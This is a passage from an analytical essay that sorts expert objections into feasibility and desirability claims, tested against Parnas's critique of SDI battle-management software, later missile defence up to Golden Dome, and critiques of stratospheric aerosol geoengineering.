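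Some experts in the survey combined doubt with concern. One wrote that neural networks could never produce AGI, but that people could put AI tools where they did not belong, such as in direct control of a vehicle. That respondent worried about people relying on a machine that is not good enough, while the safety researchers worried about a machine too capable for anyone to stop. An improvement that reassured the respondent could therefore alarm the safety researchers.

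Field published these answers in February 2025, and AI models have become much more capable since then. Some of the academics who doubted that existing methods could outdo the best scientists may have changed their minds. If so, asking them about catastrophic risk again would help test whether any had dismissed it only because they thought AGI was far away. Those who had should now be more worried.

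## Which claims that SDI software could not work have held up

Academics who doubted in early 2025 that existing methods could produce AGI were judging the state of the art, and the state of the art changes. Some predictions of failure depend on it much less than others. A feasibility objection can rest on any of four grounds:

- *A law of nature or a proof.* Nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. If the law is right and covers the case, the objection is permanent.
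- *The present state of the art.* Nobody knows how to do it yet. Ordinary research can remove this objection, even research that has nothing to do with the project.
- *An opponent who adapts.* The system would work against today's threat, but somebody will change the threat. Better technology may not help, because the opponent can use it too.
- *The lack of a realistic test.* Nobody can find out whether the system works until they have to depend on it.

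Objections based on the state of the art should go out of date fastest, since progress in any related field can undermine them. The dispute over SDI's software can be used to check this. One critic wrote down his reasons in 1985, and they touched on all four grounds.

### An expert who liked the goal

On 28 June 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist who had often worked for the US military, resigned from a panel that advised SDI officials on computing and submitted eight short essays with his resignation letter. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas 1985), he argued that nobody could build trustworthy software to manage the battle. The software would have to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had succeeded.

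Parnas wrote that his conclusions were "not based on political or policy judgments". He had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft and had not objected to military research before. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), he called Reagan's goal of ending the fear of nuclear weapons "laudable". Belief overkill is therefore an unlikely explanation for his doubts. His moral complaint was about honesty. According to the introduction to an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he did not want to take part in what he saw as a fraud on the public.

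| What Parnas claimed | Ground |
|---|---|
| Software differs from other engineering products in a way that better technology will not remove | Closest to a law of nature |
| The proofs of correctness he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines | State of the art |
| Automatic programming and AI would not solve the problem | State of the art |
| Twenty more years of research would not make the system possible to build | A forecast about the state of the art |
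| Programmers cannot know in advance how enemy warheads and decoys will behave | An opponent who adapts |
| Nobody can test the system under realistic conditions before a war | Lack of a realistic test |

Small changes affect software less predictably than they affect other products, such as bridges. A bridge that holds 30 lorries will also hold 20, because a small change in load causes a small change in strain. A program that copes with 10 missiles and with 30 may still fail at 20, because a single changed value can send it down a different path. Testing every case would take far too long. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) cites a calculation that checking every sum on an eight-digit calculator, at one a second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

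This shows that testing alone cannot guarantee that a program is correct, but a mathematical proof can cover every case at once. Parnas knew that many researchers hoped to use logic to analyze software as engineers use calculus to analyze bridges, but he reported that progress was very slow. So even his most general claim was partly about the methods available at the time, and he did not prove that reliable software on this scale was impossible.

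### Proofs and programs since 1985

To verify a program, researchers write a *specification*, a precise statement of what it should do, and then prove that the program always does it. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) did this in *seL4* for a complete operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines and the proof at 200,000. Parnas had also warned that nobody should rely on a long proof that only its author has read, but a computer checked every step of this one.

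SDI's software would have been far larger than seL4, with estimates for battle management ranging from 7 million to 60 million lines. Slides by NICTA (2009), the Australian research centre where the seL4 team worked, suggest that repeating the seL4 verification would take six person-years. At that rate, 10 million lines would take about 8,000 person-years, or 1,000 people working for eight years. This estimate is optimistic, because the parts of a large program interact, so each new part can complicate the proofs of the others. Still, a superpower could have staffed a project several times that size.

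SDI's software posed technical difficulties besides its size. It would have run on a network of computers while an enemy was destroying some of them. Proofs are much harder when several processes run at once, and Klein and colleagues largely avoided this and kept to a single processor. They also assumed that the hardware worked. Parnas had raised the problems of concurrency and hardware failure, and the seL4 proof solves neither.

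By 2026 machine-checked proofs had become much longer, with the one for the Riemann hypothesis running to 17 million lines. The seL4 team needed about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of C. At that ratio, a 17-million-line proof would cover more than 600,000 lines of C. The comparison is very rough because the two proofs are in different languages and about different things, but Parnas's premise about how much a machine can check is out of date.

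Parnas's view of automatic programming has also held up poorly. He called it a euphemism for writing in a higher-level language than programmers had before, and he didn't expect it to improve reliability drastically. AI models now write working software from instructions in ordinary English, which is a much bigger change than he expected.

Parnas was closer to right about AI as it existed in 1985. He distrusted programs built from experts' rules of thumb, because the rules turned out to be inconsistent and incomplete. He also doubted that anyone was an expert at telling warheads from decoys in flight, which would leave programmers with no rules to copy. Today's models learn from examples, so they do not need such experts, but they would need examples of the decoys the enemy was going to use, and an enemy has good reason to hide those. His complaint that "one never knows when the program will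 fail" also applies to these models.

The 20 years in his forecast ended in 2005, four years before the seL4 proof. We cannot say that events confirmed the forecast, because nobody ever built SDI, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*. But nobody had shown by 2005 that the kind of software SDI needed was possible.

That same year Halpern (2005), a programmer with nearly 50 years' experience, argued in a reply, *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, that software has bugs mainly because customers will not pay to get rid of them. He guessed that a thoroughly debugged copy of Microsoft Word would cost nearly $2,000 instead of $200, and thought that a government defending itself against nuclear attack would gladly pay the difference. He also quoted Parnas's 1999 remark that the most promising ideas in software engineering had been around for years but that people were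 not using them properly. The seL4 kernel supports Halpern's case, at least for a small program whose designers could say exactly what it had to do.

### The missing specification

Proving that a program matches its specification is of little use if the specification is wrong. If the specification describes the wrong decoys, a program that matches it perfectly will shoot at the wrong objects. Parnas made this point when he wrote that, even if size were not a problem, the lack of specifications "would make the ...".

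Specifications contain mistakes even when nobody is trying to defeat the software. According to NICTA's slides, testing found 16 bugs in the seL4 kernel, and verification then found 160 more in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. The team could correct the specification because they decided what the kernel was for. But Soviet engineers would have decided part of what SDI software had to deal with, and they could have changed it on the day of the attack.

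The Soviets would also have had some control over how often the Americans rewrote their software. The Office of Technology Assessment's staff warned that changes to a complex program eventually introduce more errors than they remove. AI that can quickly rewrite and recheck a program should reduce this problem, but only for countermeasures the defenders discover before the war. Soviet engineers could also have used the same AI to design better decoys.

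### McCarthy's telephone network

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the founders of AI research, did not think the lack of a realistic test was a serious obstacle. His replies to the critics survive as drafts in his computer files, and it is unclear whether he published any of them. In a draft letter of 31 July 1985, McCarthy (1985) pointed to AT&T's telephone-switching program, which he said had 50 million lines and had worked well from the moment it went into operation, although nobody had tested it in "battle". He argued that SDI's programmers could prove parts of their program correct and simulate battles more demanding than a real attack. A draft from the following week, *Statement on SDI* (1985), adds that no principle of computer science rules out 10 million or 100 million correct lines of code.

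McCarthy was right that there was no such principle and right to expect more from proofs than Parnas did, but the telephone network was a poor example. The Office of Technology Assessment's staff put the software for one of AT&T's main switching systems at around 3 million to 4 million lines, although McCarthy may have been counting the software for the whole network. The staff also quoted a letter to Congress from engineers who designed and maintained AT&T's switches. The engineers wrote that new equipment "rarely performs reliably" when it is first added to the network, and that new software has about one error per thousand lines even after rigorous testing. At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would have about 10,000 errors when it was first used in battle.

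AT&T could route calls around a faulty switch during repairs. The staff listed seven features of systems that people have learned to trust, including long use, a predictable environment, stable requirements and failures that do little harm. The telephone network had all seven. SDI lacked five of them, and nobody could judge the other two, a simple design and a disciplined development effort, until the project was further along.

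Simulated battles would have helped less than McCarthy hoped. A simulation can include more missiles than any real attack and still leave out the trick the enemy uses. Engineers normally check a simulation by comparing its predictions with what happens, but the staff could not see where anyone would get real data on mass launches, nuclear explosions in space or an enemy's choice of countermeasures.

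Live tests often reveal errors that earlier testing missed. When the US Navy fired 20 target missiles to test its Aegis ship-defence system at sea, it found several software errors, which cost about $450,000 to fix. Backup systems can also cause problems. Before one of the first space shuttle launches, a backup computer running a different program failed to synchronise with the four main ones, and NASA had to postpone the flight by a day.

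The Office of Technology Assessment's staff concluded that there was a significant probability that SDI's software would fail catastrophically in its first battle. They defined catastrophic failure as performance at 10 per cent or less of what the designers expected, such as stopping only 1,000 of 10,000 warheads. They thought that the software's dependability would always be in doubt, and that no foreseeable advance in software engineering would change this. The study is not fully independent support for Parnas's view, because he sat on its advisory panel, but the panel also included O'Dean Judd, who became SDI's chief scientist.

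Some experts disagreed, including Frederick Brooks, who was known for arguing that no invention would suddenly make software easy. He told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why existing methods could not produce the software SDI needed. SDI officials pointed out that the United States had deployed Minuteman nuclear missiles without testing the complete system. The comparison is only partly fair, because missiles mostly fail one at a time and planners can allow for some duds, whereas an error in shared software can disable every part of a defence at once.

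### The charge of wishful thinking

In a December draft, again called *Statement on SDI* (1985), McCarthy also wrote that his colleagues were "engaging in wishful thinking", because they were too ready to believe that computer science supported positions they held for other reasons. He suggested finding out what share of the failures, delays and cost overruns in earlier large systems had come from software. His impression, from reading newspapers, was that hardware had caused most of them. Such a survey would have been useful, but it would have covered systems that engineers could test and repair in use. Parnas's main worry was that they could not do this with SDI.

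The charge does not fit Parnas, who approved of the goal. It may fit other critics, but McCarthy had preferences of his own. In his working notes from July 1985, *Computing for SDI*, he called SDI a "vital project" and described it as an effort to end mutually assured destruction. (An editing note marks the second description for deletion.) He also complained in the notes that people had confused the programme's scientific merit with "its political desirability".

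### Whether the conclusion depended on the premises that fell

Parnas's premises about proofs and automatic programming are out of date, but his points about the opponent and the lack of a realistic test still stand. We would expect this if objections based on the current state of the art go out of date fastest, although these took more than 20 years to do so. This is only one critic and one project, and the surviving points have faced less of a test because nobody built the system that might have proved them wrong.

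His conclusion did not depend on the premises that no longer hold. He argued that because of the extreme demands on the system and the lack of a test, "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". Better proofs and AI-written code would make the software more likely to work, but a president would still not know how far to trust it against an enemy who had spent years preparing to defeat it. His claim that he could not build the system, whatever resources he had, is harder to defend now because it relied more on the methods of the time.

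How much this conclusion matters depends on what the defence is for. Parnas judged the software against Reagan's hope of making nuclear weapons obsolete, and argued that the United States could not give up deterrence if nobody could trust the defence. McCarthy wrote in his notes that a defence need not be perfect to deter an attack. Adams, in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, traces part of the quarrel to this difference. Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel that Parnas had left, thought any progress towards a full defence would be a major accomplishment.

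The Office of Technology Assessment's staff saw some merit in the modest aim, since even doubtful software would leave Soviet planners uncertain. The risk of a software failure might be acceptable for a small first system that hardly changed the strategic balance. But the staff did not think the United States would want to base a major change in its nuclear strategy on software it had little confidence in.

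Both of the objections that have lasted are weaker if the defence only has to stop a few missiles. Halpern was thinking mainly of such an attack from a country like North Korea or Iran, which might not have good decoys. He argued that predicting a missile's path is the kind of work computers do well, and by 2005 American interceptors had already hit several test targets. Engineers can also test a small defence much more realistically, since they can fire three missiles at a system meant to stop three.

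## Missile defence from the end of SDI to Golden Dome

The United States never built the shield Reagan described, but it did build a small defence of the kind Halpern had in mind. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system (GMD) has 44 interceptors in silos in Alaska and California, meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. Each interceptor releases a *kill vehicle* about 1.4 metres long, which destroys a warhead by colliding with it, a method engineers call *hit-to-kill*.

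### Hitting a bullet with a bullet

Some earlier interceptors carried nuclear weapons, so they only had to get near their targets. A kill vehicle has to hit an object about a metre long travelling at more than 7 kilometres a second. If the two approach each other at 10 kilometres a second, they cover a metre in a ten-thousandth of a second, so a timing error that small can mean a miss. The kill vehicle uses an infrared sensor and small thrusters to correct its course. Sceptics who thought interception impractical compared it to hitting a bullet with a bullet, but that comparison leaves out the kill vehicle's ability to steer.

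Tests have disproved the claim that hit-to-kill would never work. GMD's interceptors destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024, according to the American Physical Society. In November 2020, a Navy ship used an interceptor designed to stop shorter-range missiles to hit a target with the range of an ICBM.

The tests are much weaker evidence of how GMD would perform in a war. Only two used targets with the range of an ICBM. In every successful test, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. When testers included decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. Nobody has tested GMD against several missiles at once.

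The record is partly a result of haste. President George W. Bush wanted GMD in place by 2004, and his administration exempted it from the Pentagon's usual rule of testing a weapon before buying it. Most of the interceptors went into their silos before any interceptor of the same design had hit a target.

Breaking Defense (2022) reported that the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency disputed the 2022 version of the physicists' study. The Pentagon's testing office has concluded that GMD can defend the country against a small number of missiles carrying simple countermeasures if all its planned sensors are working. The physicists say GMD has "some capability" against such an attack, so their assessment is closer to the testing office's than the dispute suggests.

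### Combat in the Middle East

In the 1991 Gulf War, American Patriot interceptors hit at most a few Iraqi Scud missiles. Defences against missiles of similar or somewhat longer range have since improved greatly. When Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, roughly half failed on their own, and Israeli and American interceptors stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. In June 2025 Iran fired about 550, and Israel reported stopping 86 per cent, according to CTech's *Israel stopped 86% of missiles and 99% of drones in Iran conflict*. In the first week of the 2026 war with Iran, The National (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates had detected 205 ballistic missiles and destroyed 190. Most of the others fell into the sea. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that the United States had not independently verified the Emirati figures.

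Stopping 86 per cent of missiles saves many lives if they carry ordinary explosives, but if they carried nuclear weapons, the 14 per cent that got through would be a disaster. If a defence has an independent 86 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, its chance of stopping all ten in an attack is 0.86¹⁰, or about 22 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all ten, it would have to stop each one 99 per cent of the time.

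ICBM warheads also travel more than twice as fast as the missiles Iran fired at Israel in 2024. Most of the interceptors Israel used that year work inside the atmosphere, where air resistance strips away light decoys. Some, such as Arrow-3, work in space, so hit-to-kill has succeeded there in combat as well as in tests. But we can learn little about decoys from these successes unless the Iranian missiles carried good ones. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors*, a study of Iran's October 2024 attack, judged Israel's defence successful but too difficult to repeat for the continental United States.

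An attacker can also wear down a defence that works. During twelve days of fighting in 2025, Iran varied the timing and targets of its attacks, and Newser reports that Israel's interception rate fell from 90–95 per cent to about 86 per cent overall. American forces fired at least 39 THAAD interceptors in those twelve days, by Arms Control Wonk's count, more than the 32 the Pentagon planned to buy in the following year's budget. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they fired more than 200 in defence of Israel in 2026, roughly half the total stock.

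### Why decoys and salvoes still defeat a defence

Suppose North Korea fires ten missiles with one warhead each. GMD's interceptors have hit 55 per cent of the time in tests. If commanders fire four at each warhead, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.45⁴, or about 96 per cent. The chance of stopping all ten warheads is then about 66 per cent, and the attempt uses 40 of the 44 interceptors.

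Now suppose each missile also releases balloons that American radars can't tell from warheads. The commanders have to shoot at everything.

| Decoys per missile | Objects to shoot at | Interceptors per object | Chance of stopping all ten warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | About 66 per cent |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | About 10 per cent |
| 9 | 100 | Less than one for every two objects | Practically none |

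These figures overstate the defence's chances because they treat each interceptor's miss as independent. A decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next one too.

An attacker does not need decoys that look like warheads, because it can put the warhead inside a balloon and release empty balloons beside it. The kill vehicle can do little to tell them apart, because its sensor shows each object only as a point until the last few seconds. American intelligence agencies think that North Korea has probably developed countermeasures, though it has not yet shown them in a long-range missile test.

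The defence can avoid decoys by hitting the missile in its boost phase, before it releases anything. Interceptors in orbit could get close enough in time, but they keep moving, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from the launch site. The physicists estimated how many interceptors the United States would need to have enough within range of a North Korean launch. The liquid-fuel Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds, and the newer solid-fuel Hwasong-18 for only about 170.

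| Attack | Interceptors needed if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors needed if commanders have 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s at once | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s at once | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Stopping ten missiles takes ten times as many interceptors as stopping one, because all ten rise from the same region before more satellites can arrive overhead. The physicists calculated that adding a missile to a salvo would cost North Korea about $20 million and countering it would cost the United States about 1,000 times as much. Rockets have become far cheaper, which might cut the American cost tenfold or more. Even then, the defence would fail Nitze's test that stopping an extra missile should cost less than adding one.

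Missile designers could also shorten the boost phase. *Space-based Missile Defense* (Wright, 2026) cites Defense Department studies that found long-range missiles could burn out in less than a minute. An attacker could also launch cheap boosters with no warhead, or first shoot down a few satellites to open a gap in the defence. Wright examined a proposal by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton for up to 2,000 satellites weighing 40 to 80 kilograms each, and concluded that they would be too light to work, because the kill vehicle alone would weigh about 30 kilograms without fuel.

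The American Physical Society concluded in 2025 that American defences against an attack by North Korea with up to ten ICBMs have little capability and will probably still have little in 15 years. It did not assess defences against Russia or China, whose missiles are more numerous and more sophisticated.

### Whether the critics were wrong

Supporters of missile defence often argue that the sceptics have already lost the argument. *Defense Dossier* (2025), from the American Foreign Policy Council, a think tank, asserts that the United States can already build a comprehensive defence and only has to decide to do it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* replies that Israel's results with missile defence are not evidence that a national shield would work.

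Supporters of missile defence are right that hit-to-kill interceptors can hit missiles. Tom Daschle overstated the case against them in 2001 when he said there was no evidence that missile defence worked, because an interceptor had hit a mock warhead in October 1999. But supporters are wrong to conclude from such hits that a comprehensive defence is possible. Some critics made the opposite mistake, arguing that missile defence cannot work because no shield can protect every city.

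Critics who reply that they were judging a different task can be making an excuse, if they named the harder task only after engineers had managed the easier one. We can check by looking at what they wrote at the time. The 1985 Pledge specified a defence of the whole population against a Soviet attack, and nobody has come close to building one. Most of the physicists polled in the 1980s expected the Russians to find countermeasures, and countermeasures are still the main difficulty. The critics in both cases can fairly say that they were judging a different task, but a critic who simply said that interceptors would never hit anything cannot.

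Doubts about hit-to-kill interceptors were about the technology of the time, and better sensors and thrusters removed them. The objections about decoys and salvoes depend on an opponent who can adapt, and four decades of research have not removed them. The same is true of Parnas's similar objection to SDI's software.

### The end of the ABM Treaty

The objection that missile defence would be bad if it worked also changed when the aim became smaller. *Defending America* (Trachtenberg, 2025) recounts that Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 to allow a limited defence against countries such as North Korea. A few dozen interceptors could hardly neutralise Russia's arsenal, but they could worry Moscow or Beijing, depending on what the United States might build next.

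Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter considered a small national missile defence in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, published in *International Security* in 2001. They accepted that it could save a city from a hostile state with a few missiles, and could make American leaders less afraid to intervene in a regional war. They worried about how Russia and China would react, which they thought depended partly on American offensive forces. A small defence is much less threatening to a rival if the country that has it can't first destroy most of the rival's missiles.

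A defence that can't stop a full attack might still stop a weakened retaliation. This problem is most serious for China, which has had far fewer missiles than Russia. The American Physical Society's study group, which included Fetter, noted that the Navy's plans would add scores or hundreds of interceptors to GMD's 44. The total would be much larger than the number of Chinese missiles expected to survive an American first strike. The group thought that decoys could defeat these interceptors, but Chinese planners can't be sure of that. In 2016 Congress also removed the word "limited" from its description of the attacks that American defences should be able to stop.

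### Did the defences cause the new weapons?

President Vladimir Putin has announced several weapons as answers to American missile defence, including a large ICBM (Sarmat), gliding warheads that manoeuvre at very high speed, a nuclear-powered cruise missile (Burevestnik) and a nuclear-powered underwater drone (Poseidon). China has developed decoys, manoeuvring warheads and missiles that carry several warheads, and the Pentagon reported in 2019 that the Chinese military "justifies" these as a response to missile defences. China also appears to be building hundreds of new missile silos.

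Putin's statements are poor evidence of what caused the Russian programmes, because a government that wants new weapons has good reason to present them as self-defence, particularly after its rival has left a treaty.

The weapons' designs are better evidence. Decoys serve only to get past a defence. An underwater drone is a slow and awkward way to deliver a nuclear weapon, and makes more sense for a government that doubts its missiles will always get through. Wright also mentions reports that Russia's new Yars-M missile gives each warhead its own small engine, partly to complicate interception. American defences, or fear of future ones, therefore very likely influenced the kinds of weapons Russia and China built.

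It is much less clear that defences caused either country to build more weapons. New silos would help Chinese missiles survive an accurate American attack even if the United States had no interceptors. The United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads for years after the 1972 treaty limited defences, and in 2010, eight years after the United States left that treaty, it agreed with Russia to lower limits on long-range weapons. Many other things changed over those decades, so this doesn't show that defences had no effect. Internal Russian and Chinese records would be better evidence.

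If American missile defence did provoke new weapons, it did so even though it missed its target in almost half of its tests. Military planners look about 20 years ahead and prepare for the worst, so they respond to what a defence might become. Any such harm came from a failed or unfinished attempt, so we cannot infer from it how dangerous a working shield would be.

### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a defence of the whole country against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", a description that includes Russia and China. The programme is now called Golden Dome. In May he said it would cost $175 billion and spoke of "forever ending" the missile threat, according to Moric's *Dome of Delusion* (2025).

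The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system able to do what the order asks would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Space-based interceptors account for 60 per cent of this. DefenseScoop's *CBO estimates Golden Dome-like missile shield could cost $1.2T over 2 decades* (2026) reports that the office assumed 7,800 satellites, enough to destroy ten ICBMs in their boost phase, and warned that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm the whole system. Wilkins's *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (2026) reports an estimate of $3.6 trillion by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

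General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years and complains that outsiders have priced a system he is not building. He may be right, but they had little information to work from. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that his staff first briefed the Budget Office five days before a Senate hearing on 29 September 2026. Guetlein has also told Congress that he will not build space-based interceptors, the most expensive part of the Budget Office's design, if they prove unaffordable.

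In September 2026 Guetlein described a smaller first aim, which is now to stop an attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on US leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). At a hearing that month, Senator Angus King asked "who is protected and who isn't?" The first stage of Golden Dome, due in 2028, will mostly connect existing systems, and the second, due in 2035, will rely on new technology such as lasers.

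SDI's official aim shrank in the same way, with the same effect on the argument. The Budget Office's warning about a full-scale attack is a good argument against Trump's promise but not against Guetlein's first stage. Critics of that stage need evidence about small attacks, such as GMD's test record and the effect of a few good decoys.

By late 2026 the hardware was at an early stage. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests of components for space-based interceptors, and flight tests were due to begin in 2027. The first large trials of the whole system concentrated on software and links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Officials said the command system had passed easily but gave few details.

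Money was a more immediate problem. In August Guetlein warned that the programme was in danger without new funds. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had asked for $17.1 billion in one-time spending for 2027, and that in November a Senate committee proposed adding $9.4 billion through the regular budget instead. The senators supported Golden Dome but wanted an independent estimate of its cost. If Congress cancels the programme for lack of money, that will not show whether it would have worked.

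### The arguments for and against it

Some supporters do not promise a perfect shield. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that defences deter attacks and give leaders more time and options in a crisis. Peters (2025), in Heritage's *A Missile Defense Review for the United States*, warns that Russia and China are building missiles to constrain what the United States can do. On this view, a limited defence is useful because a rival who wanted to frighten Washington with two or three missiles would have to launch many more, and so risk full retaliation.

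This is a reasonable case for the first stage, and it does not depend on stopping every warhead in a large attack. Protecting leaders from a surprise strike also makes American retaliation more certain, and the Office of Technology Assessment considered defences of that kind the least worrying. The case for thousands of interceptors in orbit is weaker. The American Physical Society points out that interceptors deployed to stop North Korean missiles would also threaten China's missiles and could destroy other countries' satellites.

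Critics still combine both objections. *The "Golden Dome"*, a summary of a talk for an American Physical Society meeting, describes defence against large arsenals as "technologically challenging, extremely expensive, and strategically destabilizing". This closely resembles Berkeley's "technically dubious and politically unwise", but it is more careful than most of what critics wrote in the 1980s. It specifies defence against Russia or China, contrasts this with the older policy of stopping a few missiles, and calls the task challenging rather than impossible. But like the Pledge, it leaves unclear whether the instability would come from building the defence or from the defence working.

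The American Physical Society's 2025 study separates technical findings from policy judgements less carefully than its 1987 study of laser weapons, whose authors objected to being associated with political conclusions they had not studied. In 2025 the physicists set aside the possible value of a limited defence for deterrence or bargaining as outside their scope, but still concluded that the drawbacks of the midcourse programme outweigh its potential benefits. Their calculations about decoys and satellites do not depend on that judgement.

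Other critics rely on feasibility alone. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, said that if Golden Dome could guarantee safety from nuclear weapons, "one could argue that these astronomical costs would be worth it". Galbraith complained in 2001 about opponents of missile defence who conceded this. Murphy's objection would disappear if engineers found a cheap way to tell warheads from decoys, but that discovery would be bad news for anyone who fears how Russia and China would respond to a working shield.

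## Geoengineering, where most critics concede that it could cool the planet

Most critics of stratospheric aerosol injection accept that aircraft could cool the world by releasing sulphur into the stratosphere, but argue that it would be a mistake. Big volcanic eruptions have already cooled the world this way, so critics have much weaker grounds for saying it would not work than critics of missile defence, who can point to missed targets and cheap decoys.

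### Eruptions and aircraft

The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put about 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the world by about half a degree, according to opponents of the method (Siegert, Sevestre, Bentley and colleagues, 2025, *Safeguarding the polar regions from dangerous geoengineering*). An eruption is an imperfect trial because it ends quickly, while a cooling programme would have to run for decades. *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026) reports that experts disagree by a factor of two about some basic physics of the particles. An error of that size might double the number of flights needed, but the particles would still reflect sunlight.

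The sulphur would also have to be carried to the stratosphere. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs in the First 15 Years*, concluded that existing aircraft could not do this, but that developing a new high-altitude tanker would be neither technologically difficult nor prohibitively expensive. They estimated that the programme would cost about $1,500 per ton of material, or an average of $2.25 billion a year over the first 15 years. It would need about 4,000 flights in the first year, rising by 4,000 each year after that, so it would be unlikely to stay secret.

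Wagner kept the two objections apart. "We don't make any judgment about the desirability of stratospheric aerosol injection," he said in Harvard SEAS's *Calculating solar geoengineering's technical costs*. A scientist who commented on the study for the Science Media Centre was "pretty sure that this would work to cool global temperatures", but added that it would not prevent other changes, such as shifts in rainfall. Legal Planet's *Don't Believe Everything That You Read* (2018) pointed out that deployment is not the only relevant cost, and Wagner agreed. Any damage to harvests would be on top of the $2.25 billion for the cooling, and would count towards the desirability objection.

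A real test of the method would amount to deployment, because only a large injection would have measurable effects. Climate scientists writing for the blog RealClimate (2009) noted that two recent eruptions, of 1 million and 1.5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, had produced clouds that instruments could observe but no detectable climate effects. They feared that commercial interests would keep the programme going once it had begun, citing the Star Wars missile defence programme, "which has not even ever worked".

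### Robock's twenty reasons

The best-known list of objections is *20 reasons why geoengineering may be a bad idea* (2008), by Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University. Robock conceded at the start that aerosols or orbiting sunshades "(if they could be built) would cool Earth".

| Kind of objection | Robock's reasons | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Desirability objection | Changes in regional climate, including drought; ozone loss; effects on plants; acid rain; whiter skies; less sunlight for solar power; commercial control; military use; conflicts with treaties; disputes over the right temperature; doubtful moral authority | 11 |
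| Feasibility objection | Cost | 1 |
| Harm if the programme goes wrong or stops | Rapid warming after a halt; no quick way to undo too much cooling; human error | 3 |
| Harm from trying, whether or not it works | Environmental damage from the delivery system; weaker efforts to cut emissions | 2 |
| Depends on the aim or on unknown facts | Continued ocean acidification; effects on cirrus clouds; unexpected consequences | 3 |

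Some reasons could go in other rows. For example, the oceans would keep acidifying without the aerosols too, so acidification counts against the programme only if the aim is to undo all the effects of carbon dioxide. But under any fair sorting, only a small share of the reasons would be about feasibility. The feasibility objection comes near the top of the Pledge against SDI, whereas Robock listed cost fourteenth.

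Even on cost, Robock could find no definitive studies in 2008, and his figure of "a few trillion dollars" was for trillions of reflecting disks in orbit. A later version of the list, in the Royal Society of Chemistry's *Smoke and mirrors are not the solution to global warming*, has at least 27 reasons but describes putting sulphur gases into the stratosphere as "comparatively inexpensive". The list had grown while its one clear feasibility objection had weakened. In a later set of slides, Robock also moved rapid warming after geoengineering stops from tenth place to second.

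Robock's lists are not a very good example of belief overkill, although a list of 27 reasons might look like one. The later list also includes benefits of the method, such as stopping the melting of the ice caps. Even in 2008, he mentioned evidence that the scattered light might help some plants grow.

The political objections depend partly on the physical ones. An ethical assessment printed alongside Robock's list considered a case in which aerosols cooled the planet without side effects and benefited everyone equally. It argued that complaints about who decides "don't get much traction when everyone benefits". That seems right for the imagined case, but in practice some regions would gain more than others, and Russia and India might want different temperatures.

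In *Geoengineering could buy the time needed to develop a sustainable energy economy*, Whaley and Leinen (2008) replied that Robock had argued against deployment rather than research. Robock had endorsed a moderate amount of theoretical research and had a government grant to do some. But he opposed even small experiments in the stratosphere unless computer models could first show how to avoid all the known harms.

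### Hulme's three words

The geographer Mike Hulme asked the two questions separately: can science fix climate change this way and, even if it can, should we pursue it? Hulme (2014), in *Can Science Fix Climate Change?*, answered that a thermostat for the planet would be "undesirable, ungovernable and unreliable". He defined each word:

- *Undesirable*, because regulating global temperature is not the same as controlling local weather and climate.
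- *Ungovernable*, because there is no plausible and legitimate process for deciding who sets the temperature.
- *Unreliable*, because intervening in the atmosphere on this scale will have unpredictable and dangerous consequences.

These words don't exactly match the two objections. "Unreliable" sounds like a doubt about whether the thermostat would work, but Hulme uses it mostly for side effects. His point about local climate comes under "undesirable", yet it is a feasibility objection if the aim is to protect people from dangerous weather, since the programme could hit its temperature target and still not protect them.

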